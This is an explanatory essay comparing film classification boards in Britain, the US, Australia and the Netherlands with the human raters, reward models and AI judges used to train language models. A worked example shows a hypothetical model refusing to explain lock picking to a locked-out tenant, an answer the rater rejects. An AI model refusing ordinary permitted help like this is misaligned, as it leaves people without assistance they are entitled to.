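# Film Classification Boards and the Human Judges Who Train AI: Guidelines, Consistency, Appeals and Drift

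## What film boards do, and how people's judgements train AI

Film classification boards sort films by the audience they suit, usually by age, before the public sees them. A board employs or appoints examiners, who watch each film and place it in one of a handful of categories. They work from written guidelines on violence, sex, language, drugs and similar matters. Some boards began as censors. Australia's started in 1917 as the Commonwealth Film Censorship Board. Today boards mostly advise parents, though the highest categories bar children.

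Companies that develop AI systems also pay people to make judgements of this kind. An AI rater reads a model's answers and marks which is best, or whether an answer breaks a rule. Developers use thousands of these judgements to change how the model behaves. In both jobs, people must apply general written guidelines to particular, contested material, and do so consistently over time. Film boards have done this for more than a century. How much AI developers can learn from their experience depends on how similar the two jobs are.

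### Four ways to run a rating system

The British Board of Film Classification (BBFC), founded in 1912, employs its examiners as staff and calls them Compliance Officers. Local councils license cinemas, and the BBFC classifies films on their behalf. A council can raise or lower a rating in its own area, or permit a film that the board refused to rate. The rules are stricter for discs, because the Video Recordings Act 1984 requires a BBFC rating for most films on DVD or Blu-ray, with exemptions for some educational, sports, religious and music titles. The board rated 1,315 films for cinemas in 2025, more than in any earlier year, according to the BBFC (2026).

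In the United States, the film industry runs the system itself. Jack Valenti, then head of the studios' trade association, the Motion Picture Association of America (MPAA), created the Classification and Rating Administration (CARA) in 1968 as a voluntary alternative to government censorship, according to the MPAA (2018). The association, now called the Motion Picture Association, requires its members to submit every film they produce or distribute for American cinemas, under its *Classification and Rating Rules* (2020). Anyone else may submit a film and, if they dislike the rating, release it unrated. The raters are all parents, and there are usually ten to thirteen of them at a time, according to Joan Graves, then CARA's chair, in *Celebrating 50 Years of Movie Ratings*. Their job is to choose the rating they believe most American parents would choose.

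Australia has a statutory board, established in its present form by an Act of 1995. The Governor-General appoints its members on a minister's recommendation, for no more than seven years in all. The Board had the equivalent of 4.6 full-time members in the year to June 2025, according to the Australian Classification Board's *Classification Board and Classification Review Board Annual Reports 2024–25* (2025). Federal, state and territory ministers jointly approve the guidelines, the Board applies them, and the states and territories regulate sale and exhibition through their own laws. A separate Review Board reconsiders decisions on application.

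In the Netherlands, broadcasters and distributors have rated their own productions since 2001 under a scheme called Kijkwijzer ("viewing guide"), so no central panel watches the films. A document in Officiële Bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's publications portal, classes this as co-regulation. The Netherlands Institute for the Classification of Audiovisual Media (NICAM) trains the companies' staff as coders. After an exam, a coder fills in an online questionnaire about each production, and software turns the answers into an age rating (NICAM, 2014). NICAM checks the quality of the coding, and a public regulator, the Media Authority, checks the system as a whole. About 1,600 companies are affiliated, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Children and the media*.

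Real systems don't always fit neatly into these four types. The British and Australian boards now let some streaming services, including Netflix, rate their own catalogues to the board's standard. The boards then check the results.

The categories differ too. The British list below takes its categories from the Independent Cinema Office's *Classification, censorship and film certificates* and the difference between 12 and 12A from a MyJoyOnline report. Australian Classification's *How a rating is decided* sets out the scale of impact that Australian ratings follow, from "very mild" at G to "very high" at RC. The X 18+ category, for sexually explicit films, is not on that scale, but the Australian Classification Board's *Classification Board and Classification Review Board Annual Reports 2021–22* (2022) lists it among the ratings that legally restrict minors' access. The Dutch ages come from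 Better Internet for Kids' *Viewing guide Dutch audiovisual classification system*, and the information on their legal effect comes from the Compendium of Cultural Policies and Trends.

| System | Categories, mildest first | Effect on children |
|---|---|---|
| BBFC (UK) | U, PG, 12A (cinema) or 12, 15, 18, R18 | Under-12s need an adult at 12A; 12, 15 and 18 shut out anyone younger; R18 is for explicit sex films |
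| CARA (US) | G, PG, PG-13, R, NC-17 | Under-17s need a parent or guardian at R; NC-17 shuts out everyone aged 17 and under |
| Classification Board (Australia) | G, PG, M, MA 15+, R 18+, X 18+; RC (refused classification) | G, PG and M are advice; MA 15+ and above carry legal limits |
| Kijkwijzer (Netherlands) | All ages, 6, 9, 12, 14, 16, 18 | Advice at home; legal consequences in cinemas |

Similar labels can mean different things. An American R admits a child of any age who comes with a parent, while an Australian R 18+ restricts the film to adults.

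### One film, from submission to rating

*Saltburn*, a psychological thriller about a student who befriends an aristocratic classmate, was released in British cinemas in 2023 with a 15 rating. To get a rating, a distributor submits the finished film, pays a fee and fills in a form that asks which rating it would like. According to the BBFC's *How we rate films*, the board wants to know this even when it ends up disagreeing, because the answer shows what age group the distributor has in mind.

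Two Compliance Officers then watch the film together. As they watch, they tag content such as swearing, violence and nudity in an online tool, and weigh the context, the tone and the impact of particular scenes. Afterwards, according to the BBFC's *Student FAQs*, they write a short report, recommend a rating under the guidelines and draft the content advice to go with it. In most cases a manager approves the recommendation, according to the BBFC's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Especially hard cases go to the Statutory Classifiers, who are the chief executive, the president and the vice-presidents. The board publishes the minutes of their meetings on its *Statutory Classifiers Minutes* page.

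In March 2024, some months after *Saltburn* was released, a Compliance Officer showed the BBFC's Statutory Classifiers a scene in which a student undresses, lies on a freshly dug grave and grinds against the earth. According to the minutes, *Meeting of the Statutory Classifiers* (2024), they thought the scene prolonged and potentially disturbing, though limited in nudity and sexual detail. They put the film on the border between 15 and 18 and felt that its darkly comic tone was enough to justify a 15.

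The public got a 15 rating and a line of content advice: "strong sex, nudity, sexual threat, drug misuse, very strong language". The board's website can go into far more detail. BBFC's *The Hunger Games* (2026), the entry for a film released in November 2026, lists individual swear words and mentions comic innuendo. It also shows how literally the board takes the idea of rating what audiences will see. Between 14 October and 12 November, the BBFC separately classified the ordinary, IMAX and 3D versions and one for ScreenX, a format that adds footage at the sides of the screen.

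### One choice, from rater to trained model

A language model produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what should come next. A model that has learned only from a large body of existing text imitates that text well but makes a poor assistant. In 2022, Long Ouyang, Jeff Wu, Xu Jiang and colleagues at OpenAI described a remedy in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Their model, InstructGPT, was a forerunner of ChatGPT. It is dated now, but it is the clearest example of the basic human feedback pipeline.

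Suppose someone writes that she has locked herself out of her flat and asks how to pick the lock. The model produces two answers. In answer A, it refuses because burglars pick locks too. In answer B, it explains the method and suggests ringing the landlord first. A rater following written instructions picks B.

Developers use that choice, with many others, to train a second model. This reward model takes a question and an answer and returns a single number, r. The training rests on an assumption about how scores relate to choices: the bigger the gap between two answers' scores, the likelier a rater is to prefer the higher one. In symbols,

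P(rater prefers B to A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(B) − r(A))).

Equal scores give a probability of one half. If the untrained reward model scores A at 0.5 and B at 0.2, the formula gives B a 43% chance of winning. The rater chose B, so training adjusts the model's internal settings to raise B's score relative to A's. If B later leads by 2 points, the predicted chance is 88%. After tens of thousands of comparisons, the reward model can score answers that nobody has read. OpenAI's raters, a team of about 40 contractors, ranked between four and nine answers at a time. This is efficient because a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs.

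In the last step, the language model answers new questions, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty limits how far the language model can move from its starting point, because without one it tends to produce strange text that the reward model overrates. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

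Developers have since rebuilt much of this and now publish long written specifications of how a model should behave. OpenAI released its *Model Spec* in 2024, partly as guidance for the people who label training data, and revised it repeatedly in 2025. Anthropic explained in *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026) that Claude itself uses the constitution to generate training data, including rankings of possible responses. That makes Claude an AI judge, a language model that applies written criteria in place of a human rater.

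Another change is the use of rubrics, which break the verdict into a checklist for a single question. An answer to the locked-out tenant might gain points for a correct explanation and for mentioning the landlord, and lose some for a lecture on burglary. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Anisha Gunjal, Anthony Wang, Elaine Lau and colleagues trained models on medical and science questions by having an AI judge score each answer against such a checklist. People can still write many of the criteria. For *HealthBench*, OpenAI's 2025 test of medical answers, 262 physicians produced more than 48,000 criteria, which an AI judge then applied.

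Some training needs no judge. When DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its R1 reasoning model in 2025, simple programs checked the answers to mathematics and coding problems. Judging an AI's responses resembles film classification when there is no answer key to check them against.

### Agreeing and being right

The reliability and validity of judgements matter in both film classification and AI training. Reliability is how consistently different judges, or one judge at different times, give the same item the same rating. Validity is how well the ratings measure what they are meant to measure.

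Ratings can be reliable without being valid. For example, raters might compare two answers to the question of whether an astronaut on the Moon can see the Great Wall of China with the naked eye. One says yes and adds a fluent paragraph on the wall's length, while the other says no, because the wall is far too narrow. Ten raters who all grew up with the myth choose the first answer, and would choose it again next month. Their ratings are perfectly reliable, but if the developer wanted them to measure truthfulness, they aren't valid on this question, and the reward model will learn to favour the myth. Adding ten more raters who grew up with the same myth would make the figures look better without correcting the error.

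Film boards face the same problem, and it is harder for them because a film has no true rating in the way the wall has a width. CARA's raters could vote unanimously for PG-13 on a film that most American parents would have rated R, which would make them reliable but wrong by CARA's own standard. The MPAA reported in 2018 that 84% of 1,559 parents in a survey it commissioned thought the system accurate. That is some evidence of validity, though parents could be satisfied with the ratings overall even if many films were misjudged. A 2020 Dutch evaluation of NICAM, also in Officiële Bekendmakingen, covers the reliability of the classifications and the validity of the system in separate sections. Statistics on agreement between judges directly measure only reliability.

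### How far the comparison goes

Film classification and the human judging that trains AI are alike when the material is contested. Sensible people differ on whether *Saltburn* should be rated 15 and on whether an AI should help a stranger open a lock, and tone and context can change either answer. No single person can do all the judging, so the organisation has to get many people to judge as one person would. In both fields, guidelines settle the easy cases, and the hard ones lie near the borders between categories.

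The two jobs differ in what happens to a judgement afterwards. A film rating is a public decision about a named work, and the work's maker can challenge it. A distributor that dislikes a BBFC rating has 42 days to ask for a free reconsideration, at the risk of getting a stricter one, and can then appeal to the councils where the film will play. In Australia, the Board writes a report on every item it classifies, with its reasons. The AI rater's choice of answer B joins tens of thousands of others in a training set, usually without reasons that an outsider could read. The woman outside her flat never learns of that choice, and if the model refuses to help her, she has no particular decision to appeal against.

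This also changes how far a mistake spreads. If an examiner misjudges a film, the mistake mostly affects that film. One careless label in a training set has almost no effect because the other labels outweigh it, but an error that many raters share can affect every answer of the kind they misjudged, including answers to questions none of them saw.

The judgements also differ in form. An examiner places a film on a fixed scale and can find it too strong for every category except the most restrictive. In 2022, the people who rated AI answers mostly ranked them, so one answer came first even when all of them were bad. Rubrics and written specifications have narrowed this difference, because an AI judge with a checklist works much more like a Compliance Officer applying the guidelines.

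## Choosing whose standard the judges apply

Before a board writes guidelines, it has to decide whose opinion a rating should express. An examiner could give her own opinion of a film or predict what parents would think of it. She could apply the results of a public survey or a legal standard. Or she could leave opinion aside and assess whether the film might harm a child. These approaches can lead to different ratings for the same film.

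### One film under five standards

Imagine a drama about a 14-year-old girl whose brother has killed himself. The death happens off screen. The film has no sex or violence, but the characters use the F-word five times.

If examiners go by their own views, one may pass the film for 12-year-olds because she thinks it would help her son talk about a friend's death. A colleague may want his daughter to wait until she is 15. This is the easiest standard to apply, because nobody has to find out what anyone else thinks, but the rating depends on who watches the film.

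Raters at the Classification and Rating Administration (CARA) also start from their own families. CARA says they ask what they would want to know before letting their child see the film, but must then choose a rating that most American parents would agree with. The argument for this is that parents use the ratings. Under the Motion Picture Association's rules, it isn't CARA's job to improve parents' values or to assess a film's quality or social worth, so the drama would get no credit for treating grief well.

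Australia's 1995 classification Act directs the Classification Board to consider the standards that reasonable adults generally accept, along with a film's artistic or educational merit and its likely audience. Parliament chose that standard, so voters can ultimately change it, which they can't do with a trade association's rules. But Board members still have to work out for themselves what reasonable adults would accept.

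The BBFC surveys the public. Its *On-screen violence is of increased concern for UK audiences* reports that suicide and self-harm came second among the public's worries in 2023, behind sexual violence. BBFC examiners would know this, and would probably take the brother's death more seriously than the swearing.

Kijkwijzer rests on researchers' judgements of what could harm children. This gives a reason for keeping a film from a child that doesn't depend on anyone's taste, and swearing that merely annoys parents would count for little. But it is hard to know what harms children, and Kijkwijzer's designers admitted that harm is a subjective judgement. For sex and several other categories, they relied on parents' wishes and educated guesses. A standard based on harm therefore still depends on opinion where research is lacking.

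### Checking CARA's predictions against parents

CARA also surveys parents, so it can test whether its raters predict parents' views correctly. In autumn 2022 the research firm PSB Insights surveyed 1,500 parents of children aged 5 to 16 for the Motion Picture Association's *American Parents' Views on Movie Ratings*. Each parent read short descriptions of 16 imaginary films and rated them from 1 (the mildest G) to 100 (the strongest NC-17). One was a superhero film with several bloodless sword fights, one F-word and a brief sex scene without nudity. The analysts then estimated how much each element added to the score.

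The survey suggests that most parents would choose PG-13 or lower for a film with two or three F-words, and at five they split evenly between PG-13 and R. CARA's rule is much stricter. One use as an expletive requires at least a PG-13, and a second requires an R. The raters can make an exception if two-thirds of them vote that most parents would accept a PG-13 because of the context or because the words are inconspicuous.

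That estimate is limited because it assumes the film contains nothing else that would worry parents, and because parents who read "five uses of the F-word" don't hear who says it to whom. Still, under the rule, CARA's raters need a two-thirds majority to give the rating most parents would. The rule doesn't seem to predict parents' views accurately, though there may be other good reasons for a fixed rule about swearing.

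Despite this mismatch, most parents approve of the ratings overall. The Motion Picture Association's *MPA Film Ratings Maintain High Trust Among Vast Majority of American Parents* (2026) reports that 83% of 1,502 parents surveyed called the ratings accurate, and 85% thought the films they had seen in the past year had the appropriate rating. Asking parents to rate the imaginary films is a better way to find a particular rule they would change, because they had to choose the ratings themselves.

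### How the BBFC consults

The BBFC consults the public every four to five years and then revises its guidelines. More than 10,000 people took part in 2013 and 12,000 in 2023.

The 2013 consultation had three stages, according to the BBFC (2014). The board first sent hundreds of films and videos to households and asked people what they thought of the ratings. It then held focus groups in England, Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland on subjects such as sex, violence and language. Over the summer, several thousand people filled in questionnaires about classification in general and about 60 particular titles.

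The BBFC (2019) gives a much fuller account of the next round, in 2018. Researchers ran 32 two-hour focus groups, 26 with adults and six with teenagers. Most of the adult groups were mothers or fathers, split by social class and their children's ages, and four were for Hindi- or Tamil-speaking viewers of South Asian films. Participants watched three or four films beforehand, then discussed clips that BBFC staff had picked to raise a particular issue, such as discriminatory language.

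The researchers then carried out 10,091 interviews. They kept several groups of respondents separate because an overall average would have hidden the differences between them. A sample of the general public answered a six-minute online survey. People who had recently seen at least one film on a list of 62 gave longer interviews at home and said whether they agreed with the ratings of the films they had seen. Teenagers had their own survey. Visitors to the board's website could also volunteer, but they were mostly young men, many of them film professionals or enthusiasts with strong views on the guidelines, and combining their answers with those of parents would have given film enthusiasts a large say in what children can watch.

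The make-up of a sample can also affect the standard in less obvious ways. People who practised a religion were more likely to think films were rated too low. They made up 29% of the film viewers in 2013 but only 16% in 2018. The BBFC thought this might partly explain why attitudes had become more liberal overall.

For the 2023 round, the board's researchers used 33 feature films and about 150 clips. They held cinema screenings, ran film parties where teenagers watched with their friends, and set up a separate online community where people could discuss material about sexual violence more openly. The board's chief executive, Austin (2024), writes in *Changing with the times* that the researchers were especially interested in borderline material. They asked people whether they would give it the higher or the lower rating, and why.

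The board, not the public, writes the guidelines, and it changes the text where respondents consistently wanted something stricter or looser than its current practice. In 2013, respondents wanted less bad language in U films but more flexibility about very strong language at 15, and the 2014 guidelines reflected both. The board may also take expert advice, as it did before relaxing its policy on solvent misuse, which respondents in 2023 had found too cautious. The BBFC therefore combines two standards, with public opinion first and possible harm as a check on it.

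### Critics of the consultations

Some people think these exercises mainly produce the answers the board wants. In Desperate Living's *The BBFC Doesn't Know What It Is Doing* (2024), the critic David Flint complained that the board had published only a press release about its 2023 research, so nobody could check it for leading questions. In a comment below the article, a reader who claimed to have taken the online survey said it asked whether there was too much violence in the higher categories. The reader wanted to answer no, but said the only options were "far too much", "a little too much" and not knowing.

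If the reader remembered correctly, that was a bad question, because the answers could only push the board towards strictness, but this is one anonymous recollection. As for publication, Austin wrote in June 2024 that the full report was available online, and the board's report on the 2018 round lists the questionnaires in an appendix.

The board's main evidence that it is in step with the public is that 92% of film viewers, in both 2013 and 2018, agreed with the ratings of the films they had seen. Even *The Woman in Black*, a ghost story that had drawn more complaints than any other film in four years, had 89% support for its 12A. That result is useful because it shows how badly complaints can misrepresent what most viewers think, but I would put less weight on the 92%.

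The score comes from asking people whether they agree with a rating that a trusted board has already given, and it's easy to say yes. A somewhat stricter board might have scored about as well.

The borderline clips are a harder test, because people have to choose between two ratings. In 2023 they often chose the higher one for violence, and the board tightened its guidelines in response, so the consultation did more than endorse existing practice. But Austin calls the changes "relatively minimal". Perhaps the board was already close to public opinion, or perhaps its staff didn't pick the material that would have shown a gap.

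Flint also objects to consulting the public at all. He thinks opinion on sex and violence changes with the news, and that a board with a century of expertise should not be swayed by it. This objection is more convincing for an 18 or a refusal to classify than for a PG. A PG is advice to parents, so it makes sense for it to reflect what parents think. An 18 keeps a 17-year-old out of the cinema whatever his parents think, and a refusal to classify a film affects adults as well. A majority's distaste is a weaker reason for restrictions like these.

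### How far countries differ

In 2014 Price, Palsson and Gentile measured how much weight different countries give to sex, violence and profanity when rating films. They took more than 1,000 films that Screen It or Kids in Mind, two American review services, had scored for each kind of content, and compared the scores with each country's ratings to see which content went with a mature rating.

Among English-speaking countries, the United States gave the most weight to profanity and the least to violence. Of all the countries, the Scandinavian ones gave the most weight to violence and the least to sex. The United States and Asian countries were the strictest about sex. A bloody film with no sex or swearing would therefore tend to get a more lenient rating in the United States than in Sweden, while a gentle film with a sex scene would tend to get a stricter one.

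Price and colleagues found the American pattern puzzling, since the evidence of harm to children is strongest for violence. The pattern makes more sense if CARA is reflecting parents' views, as it says it does. In its 2022 survey, American parents were more worried about their children seeing graphic sex scenes than graphic violence. A board that set out to prevent harm would have to overrule those parents.

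Film boards can accept these differences because each country rates the film for itself, but AI developers often offer the same model in many countries at once.

### Whose standard AI raters apply

When Anthropic collected its Helpful and Harmless dataset in 2022, it mostly let raters decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. According to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), only 115 people made the dataset's 169,352 comparisons, an average of nearly 1,500 each. A later dataset, PRISM, drew on 1,500 people, but 99% of its comparisons were in English.

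Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, found that recruiting more varied raters isn't enough. They showed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India everyday requests to a chatbot, each with four possible answers that reflected different values. Someone struggling with a loss, for example, might get an answer that draws on religious faith or a secular one about healing taking time. People within every country disagreed widely about which answers they preferred.

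The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models. The models' English answers leaned almost entirely towards secular values and self-expression, and matched only 41% of people's preferences. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may differ. But the result shows a problem with asking raters to choose among answers a model has written. If all four answers are secular, a religious rater cannot record what she wanted, and hiring more religious raters won't help. The BBFC faces a milder version of this problem when its staff choose the clips.

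Zhang and colleagues tried a simple fix, asking a single model to write four answers at once that reflected diverse values. The share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%. They then tested whether models could learn particular values from such sets, using an AI judge in place of raters who held those values. Training on the usual answers barely changed the models, but after training on the varied ones, they beat their original versions in roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons.

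The team used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 requests, so a developer can see where raters disagree before deciding what to do about it.

### Asking the public how AI should behave

Raters judge individual answers, but a developer can also ask the public about the rules. In 2023 Anthropic invited about 1,000 Americans to vote on rules for a chatbot or add their own, according to its *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023). Axios' *Anthropic tests AI rules for the people, by the people* (2023) reports that the company reduced the results to 75 principles and already had 58 of its own. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) reports that a model trained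 on the public's principles did as well as or better than one trained on Anthropic's.

In Anthropic's current document, *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) credit company staff, outside reviewers and "several Claude models", so it is closer to an expert standard than to one based on a survey.

OpenAI ran an exercise in 2025 that looks more like a BBFC consultation. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that about 1,000 people in 19 countries each saw five to 20 requests on which reasonable people might differ. They ranked four answers to each request and explained their choices. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to OpenAI's Model Spec. People agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time, and differed mostly on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

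Unlike the BBFC's 92%, the 80% measures participants' agreement with an AI model's reading of the Model Spec, which they never read themselves. OpenAI had previously trained that model on human preference data and acknowledges that this probably influenced its rankings, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the rules.

Staff and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to accept. According to the news aggregator LLMBase, they adopted some, including one on political content for broad audiences, but declined to allow erotica or political content tailored to particular groups. OpenAI gave a fair reason for caution, that people judging one answer at a time don't consider what happens when a model gives millions. But it didn't ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant.

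Many of the same people also wrote down what they thought a good answer should do. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) turned these views into about 15,000 criteria for 986 requests, with ratings from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). Some criteria contradict each other. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one person wanted no religious commentary and another wanted the Islamic context. The full dataset keeps both criteria, while a shorter version keeps up to four popular, compatible criteria for each request. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the shorter version often reflects participants' dominant views.

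The criteria were used to score new answers in a test with 982 people. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The scores matched the crowd's average ranking on about 75% of pairs, so the criteria predict the group's view considerably better than an individual's. CARA's standard has the same limitation, since a rating that suits most parents can still be wrong for a particular family.

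All these exercises take up people's time, and the public can't easily comment on technical rules or confidential plans. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could speak for people instead. 746 people helped divide a budget among AI safety priorities by joining a discussion themselves, sending an agent that had interviewed them, or giving their views to a single AI model that decided alone. People liked taking part themselves best and the single model least. Sending an agent closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between those two, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. However, the other members of the discussion were AI agents playing invented people, so the experiment doesn't show how people would feel about losing an argument to an agent representing another real person.

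Anthis and colleagues also ran nearly 6,000 discussions among agents that represented simulated people. An agent got more of what its person wanted if that person had told it to write longer messages or be less cooperative. It also did better if it spoke later, or if it ran on Claude Opus 5 rather than one of the four other models. A public consultation run this way could give more influence to people who know how to instruct an agent or can afford a better one.

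## Writing the guidelines: fixed rules and judgement in context

Once a board knows whose opinion its ratings should express, it has to put that opinion into words that several examiners can apply to future films. It could list what a film may not show. It could let examiners judge each film and tell outsiders little about how they do it. Or it could publish guidelines that describe roughly how strong the violence, sex or language can be in each category.

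### From prohibitions to thresholds

Before CARA existed, Hollywood followed a list of prohibitions called the Production Code, often known as the Hays Code after the first president of the studios' association. The major studios had to submit every film for approval before distributing it. According to the Motion Picture Association (2010), the Code banned depictions of childbirth, criticism of religion, "lustful" kissing and "suggestive" dancing. Actors playing a married couple in bed typically each had to keep one foot on the floor.

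Censors could easily check where an actor's foot was, but they could disagree about whether a kiss was lustful, so even a long and detailed list left a good deal to their judgement. Such a list also suits only a decision to pass or reject. A birth scene broke the Code however tactfully the director had filmed it and whoever the audience would be. A board with five or more categories has to decide how much of something to allow in each.

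For most of its history, CARA told the public little about how its raters reached their decisions. It had written rules, but the raters' ballots are confidential. In November 2025, Deseret News (2025) reported that the association had quietly put a guide online to explain the short descriptions that accompany its ratings. Scott Young, a consultant who spent more than 30 years on the ratings board, called it "the most information that they've ever given out".

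When a board doesn't publish its guidelines, raters can respond to each film as a whole, and studios can't trim a film to fit just within a limit. But film-makers can't tell whether the raters treated them like everyone else, and parents have to guess what a rating covers.

The new guide, the Motion Picture Association's *Common Descriptor Elements*, is surprisingly exact in places. "Strong bloody" violence is both brutal and very bloody. "Strong/bloody" is a step down, because some scenes are brutal and some are bloody but most aren't both. When a slash joins "violence" and "action", the one that outweighs the other comes first, so "violence/action" means more violence than action. Few parents had probably worked out these distinctions for themselves.

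The British board publishes full guidelines, in force since May 2024, and nine short guides with case studies of real films, according to the BBFC's *Our new Classification Guidelines. Shaped by you*. For each issue, the guidelines describe what is acceptable at each rating. They use words of degree, such as "moderate" and "infrequent", where the Hays Code used outright bans. Australia's ratings also depend on degree, measured on the scale of impact described earlier.

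### Counting the F-word

Most of CARA's standards are a matter of degree too, but raters apply the F-word rule by counting. A second use as an expletive means an R unless two-thirds of them vote for an exception. The Motion Picture Association's rules require an R for even a single use in the sexual sense. A character in a PG-13 film can normally shout the word once after hitting his thumb with a hammer, but he can't use it to describe having sex.

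This makes ratings easier to predict. A screenwriter can count the F-words in her script before filming, and an editor who finds two can cut one. According to CNBC, *The Batman* was able to stay PG-13 because it uses the F-word only once, though it is full of other swearing. Raters also have little to argue about, since they will all get the same total.

But the total is a poor guide to how a scene will affect a child. A father who screams the word once into his small daughter's face has used it as often as the man with the hammer. The rule would give an R to a film in which a frightened woman whispers it three times as a lift starts to fall, though most parents would probably worry more about the father.

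CARA's raters can make an exception for a film with a second F-word by special vote. CARA's chair, Kelly McMahon, told CNBC that exceptions usually involve a word repeated within a short time or used in an emotional scene. At least five raters watch each film, and a simple majority normally decides the rating. With five raters, three can choose an ordinary rating, but an exception needs four, so raters who want to be lenient have to persuade more of their colleagues. If CARA dropped its numerical limit on F-words and asked only whether most parents would accept the language, the raters would have to argue about every film with a second one.

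The exception now has its own numerical limit. McMahon said that a film with more than three F-words probably couldn't stay at PG-13. The Motion Picture Association's guide for parents gives the same limit, allowing one use at PG-13 and, "although not the norm, possibly one or two more". The guide adds that it doesn't replace the rules for film-makers. The short definition of PG-13 on the association's website leaves out the count, so parents who read only that won't learn about the limit.

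Even counting requires some judgement, because someone has to decide what to count. CARA once treated the F-word combined with "mother" as sexual. McMahon said that people now use it more as an expletive, so a PG-13 film may include it once. CARA could make that change without rewriting the rule. Under the written rules, a film that uses the F-word sexually can avoid an R through the special vote, but McMahon said that such a film automatically gets an R.

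CARA has a few other fixed limits. A PG film may not contain drug use, and a film's theme alone can't take it above PG-13. Together, these limits can produce odd results. In the imaginary drama about a girl whose brother has killed himself, the suicide happens off screen, so the subject could lead to a PG-13 at most, while the five F-words would almost certainly give the film an R.

### How context changes a British rating

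BBFC examiners can't apply most of their thresholds by counting. According to the BBFC's guide to violence, a 12A film may contain moderate violence but should not dwell on detail. Gory images should be infrequent and have some justification, such as medical detail or a fantasy setting. At 15 the violence may be strong, and even the strongest gory images may appear if the context justifies them. But the film should not focus for long on pain or suffering, and prolonged sadistic violence is unlikely to be acceptable.

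In a war film, a medic might tie a tourniquet around a soldier's leg that shrapnel has torn open. The camera shows the wound for a second, and the story moves on. An examiner could pass that at 12A because the gore is brief and has a medical reason. If the film returns to the wound in scene after scene, the gory images are no longer infrequent, and a 15 becomes more likely even though no single shot is worse.

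Now suppose an enemy officer presses his boot on the wound to make the soldier talk, and the camera stays on the soldier's face for a minute while he screams. This version may show less blood, but it dwells on his suffering and could be an 18. A change of tone can lower the rating. If the soldier is a troll in a comic fantasy who hops about complaining while green blood squirts from his leg, a 12A is plausible again.

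This flexibility means two examiners could easily disagree about the boot, and a distributor can't be sure of the answer either. Under CARA's rule, by contrast, anyone with a script can count the swear words.

The BBFC also considers how often a film uses the F-word, but the number matters less. Its guide to language discusses a tender romance about two lonely older people that uses the word seven times. The guidelines call for strong language to be infrequent at 12A, and seven uses is more than the board typically permits, but the guide adds that context can also be very important. In America, seven would be far more than CARA's chair thought a film could contain and still be rated PG-13.

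Context matters even more for discriminatory language, because the same word can be an insult in one scene and a joke among friends in another. A list of banned words couldn't account for such differences. According to the BBFC's guide to discrimination, examiners consider the speaker's intent, when the film was made and whether it has a historical setting. A word that a group has reclaimed may now get a lower rating when a member of that group uses it.

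### Earlier films as precedents

A word like "infrequent" means little until examiners have applied it to some films. The BBFC's case studies help by providing examples. According to the guide to language, "a-hole" contributed to the PG rating of *Sonic the Hedgehog 2*, so an examiner who hears the same insult in another children's adventure can compare the two.

Courts give earlier decisions much more authority than CARA does. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) explains that American courts must follow past rulings, which makes the law more predictable and leaves each judge fewer ways to read it. CARA treats past ratings as useful comparisons at most. If a distributor appeals, both sides may cite films with similar content, but they must name them a few days in advance and may not cite ratings from other countries.

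The Motion Picture Association's rules also warn appeals board members that comparisons with earlier films can mislead. Members should ignore a comparison if they haven't seen the whole earlier film or don't remember it well enough, if the two films, taken as a whole, aren't comparable, or if parents' values may have changed since the earlier rating.

These warnings keep an exception from turning into a new rule. Suppose the raters allow three F-words at PG-13 because a character is dying. Another distributor might then submit a comedy with three F-words and point out that CARA has already accepted three. If only the number counted as precedent, CARA would have to agree. But a board that can always say a film is different can also ignore any precedent it finds inconvenient, so film-makers have to trust it to treat similar films alike.

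### Instructions for AI raters

AI developers face the same choice between fixed rules and personal judgement when they write instructions for raters. In 2022 Paul Röttger and colleagues named two approaches. Raters give their own opinions under descriptive instructions and apply a rule under prescriptive ones.

Raters could be asked a descriptive or a prescriptive question about the model that told a woman shut out of her flat how to pick a lock. A descriptive question would be "Do you find this answer harmful?" If six raters say no and four say yes, the developer has learned something about how opinion divides. A prescriptive question would be "Does this answer help someone break into another person's home?" If raters split six to four on that, some of them have made a mistake or the rule is unclear. Developers should ask the first kind of question to find out what people think, and the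 second to train a model to follow a particular policy. CARA's raters do some of both, starting with their own families and then predicting other parents' views.

Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset was largely descriptive. The company hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would give as good a return on its money as a smaller dataset with more checking. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) compared the raters' choices with written principles.

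They took pairs of answers from the harmlessness part of the dataset and from a second dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF. For each pair, OpenAI's GPT-4o judged which answer better followed each of 21 principles, such as being helpful or rejecting cruelty, or whether the principle favoured neither. The principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of pairs. For example, if someone has a headache, "take an aspirin" may be the more helpful answer, while "see a doctor" better follows a principle of referring people to experts. In the other pairs, either no principle favoured an answer, or every principle with a preference favoured the same one.

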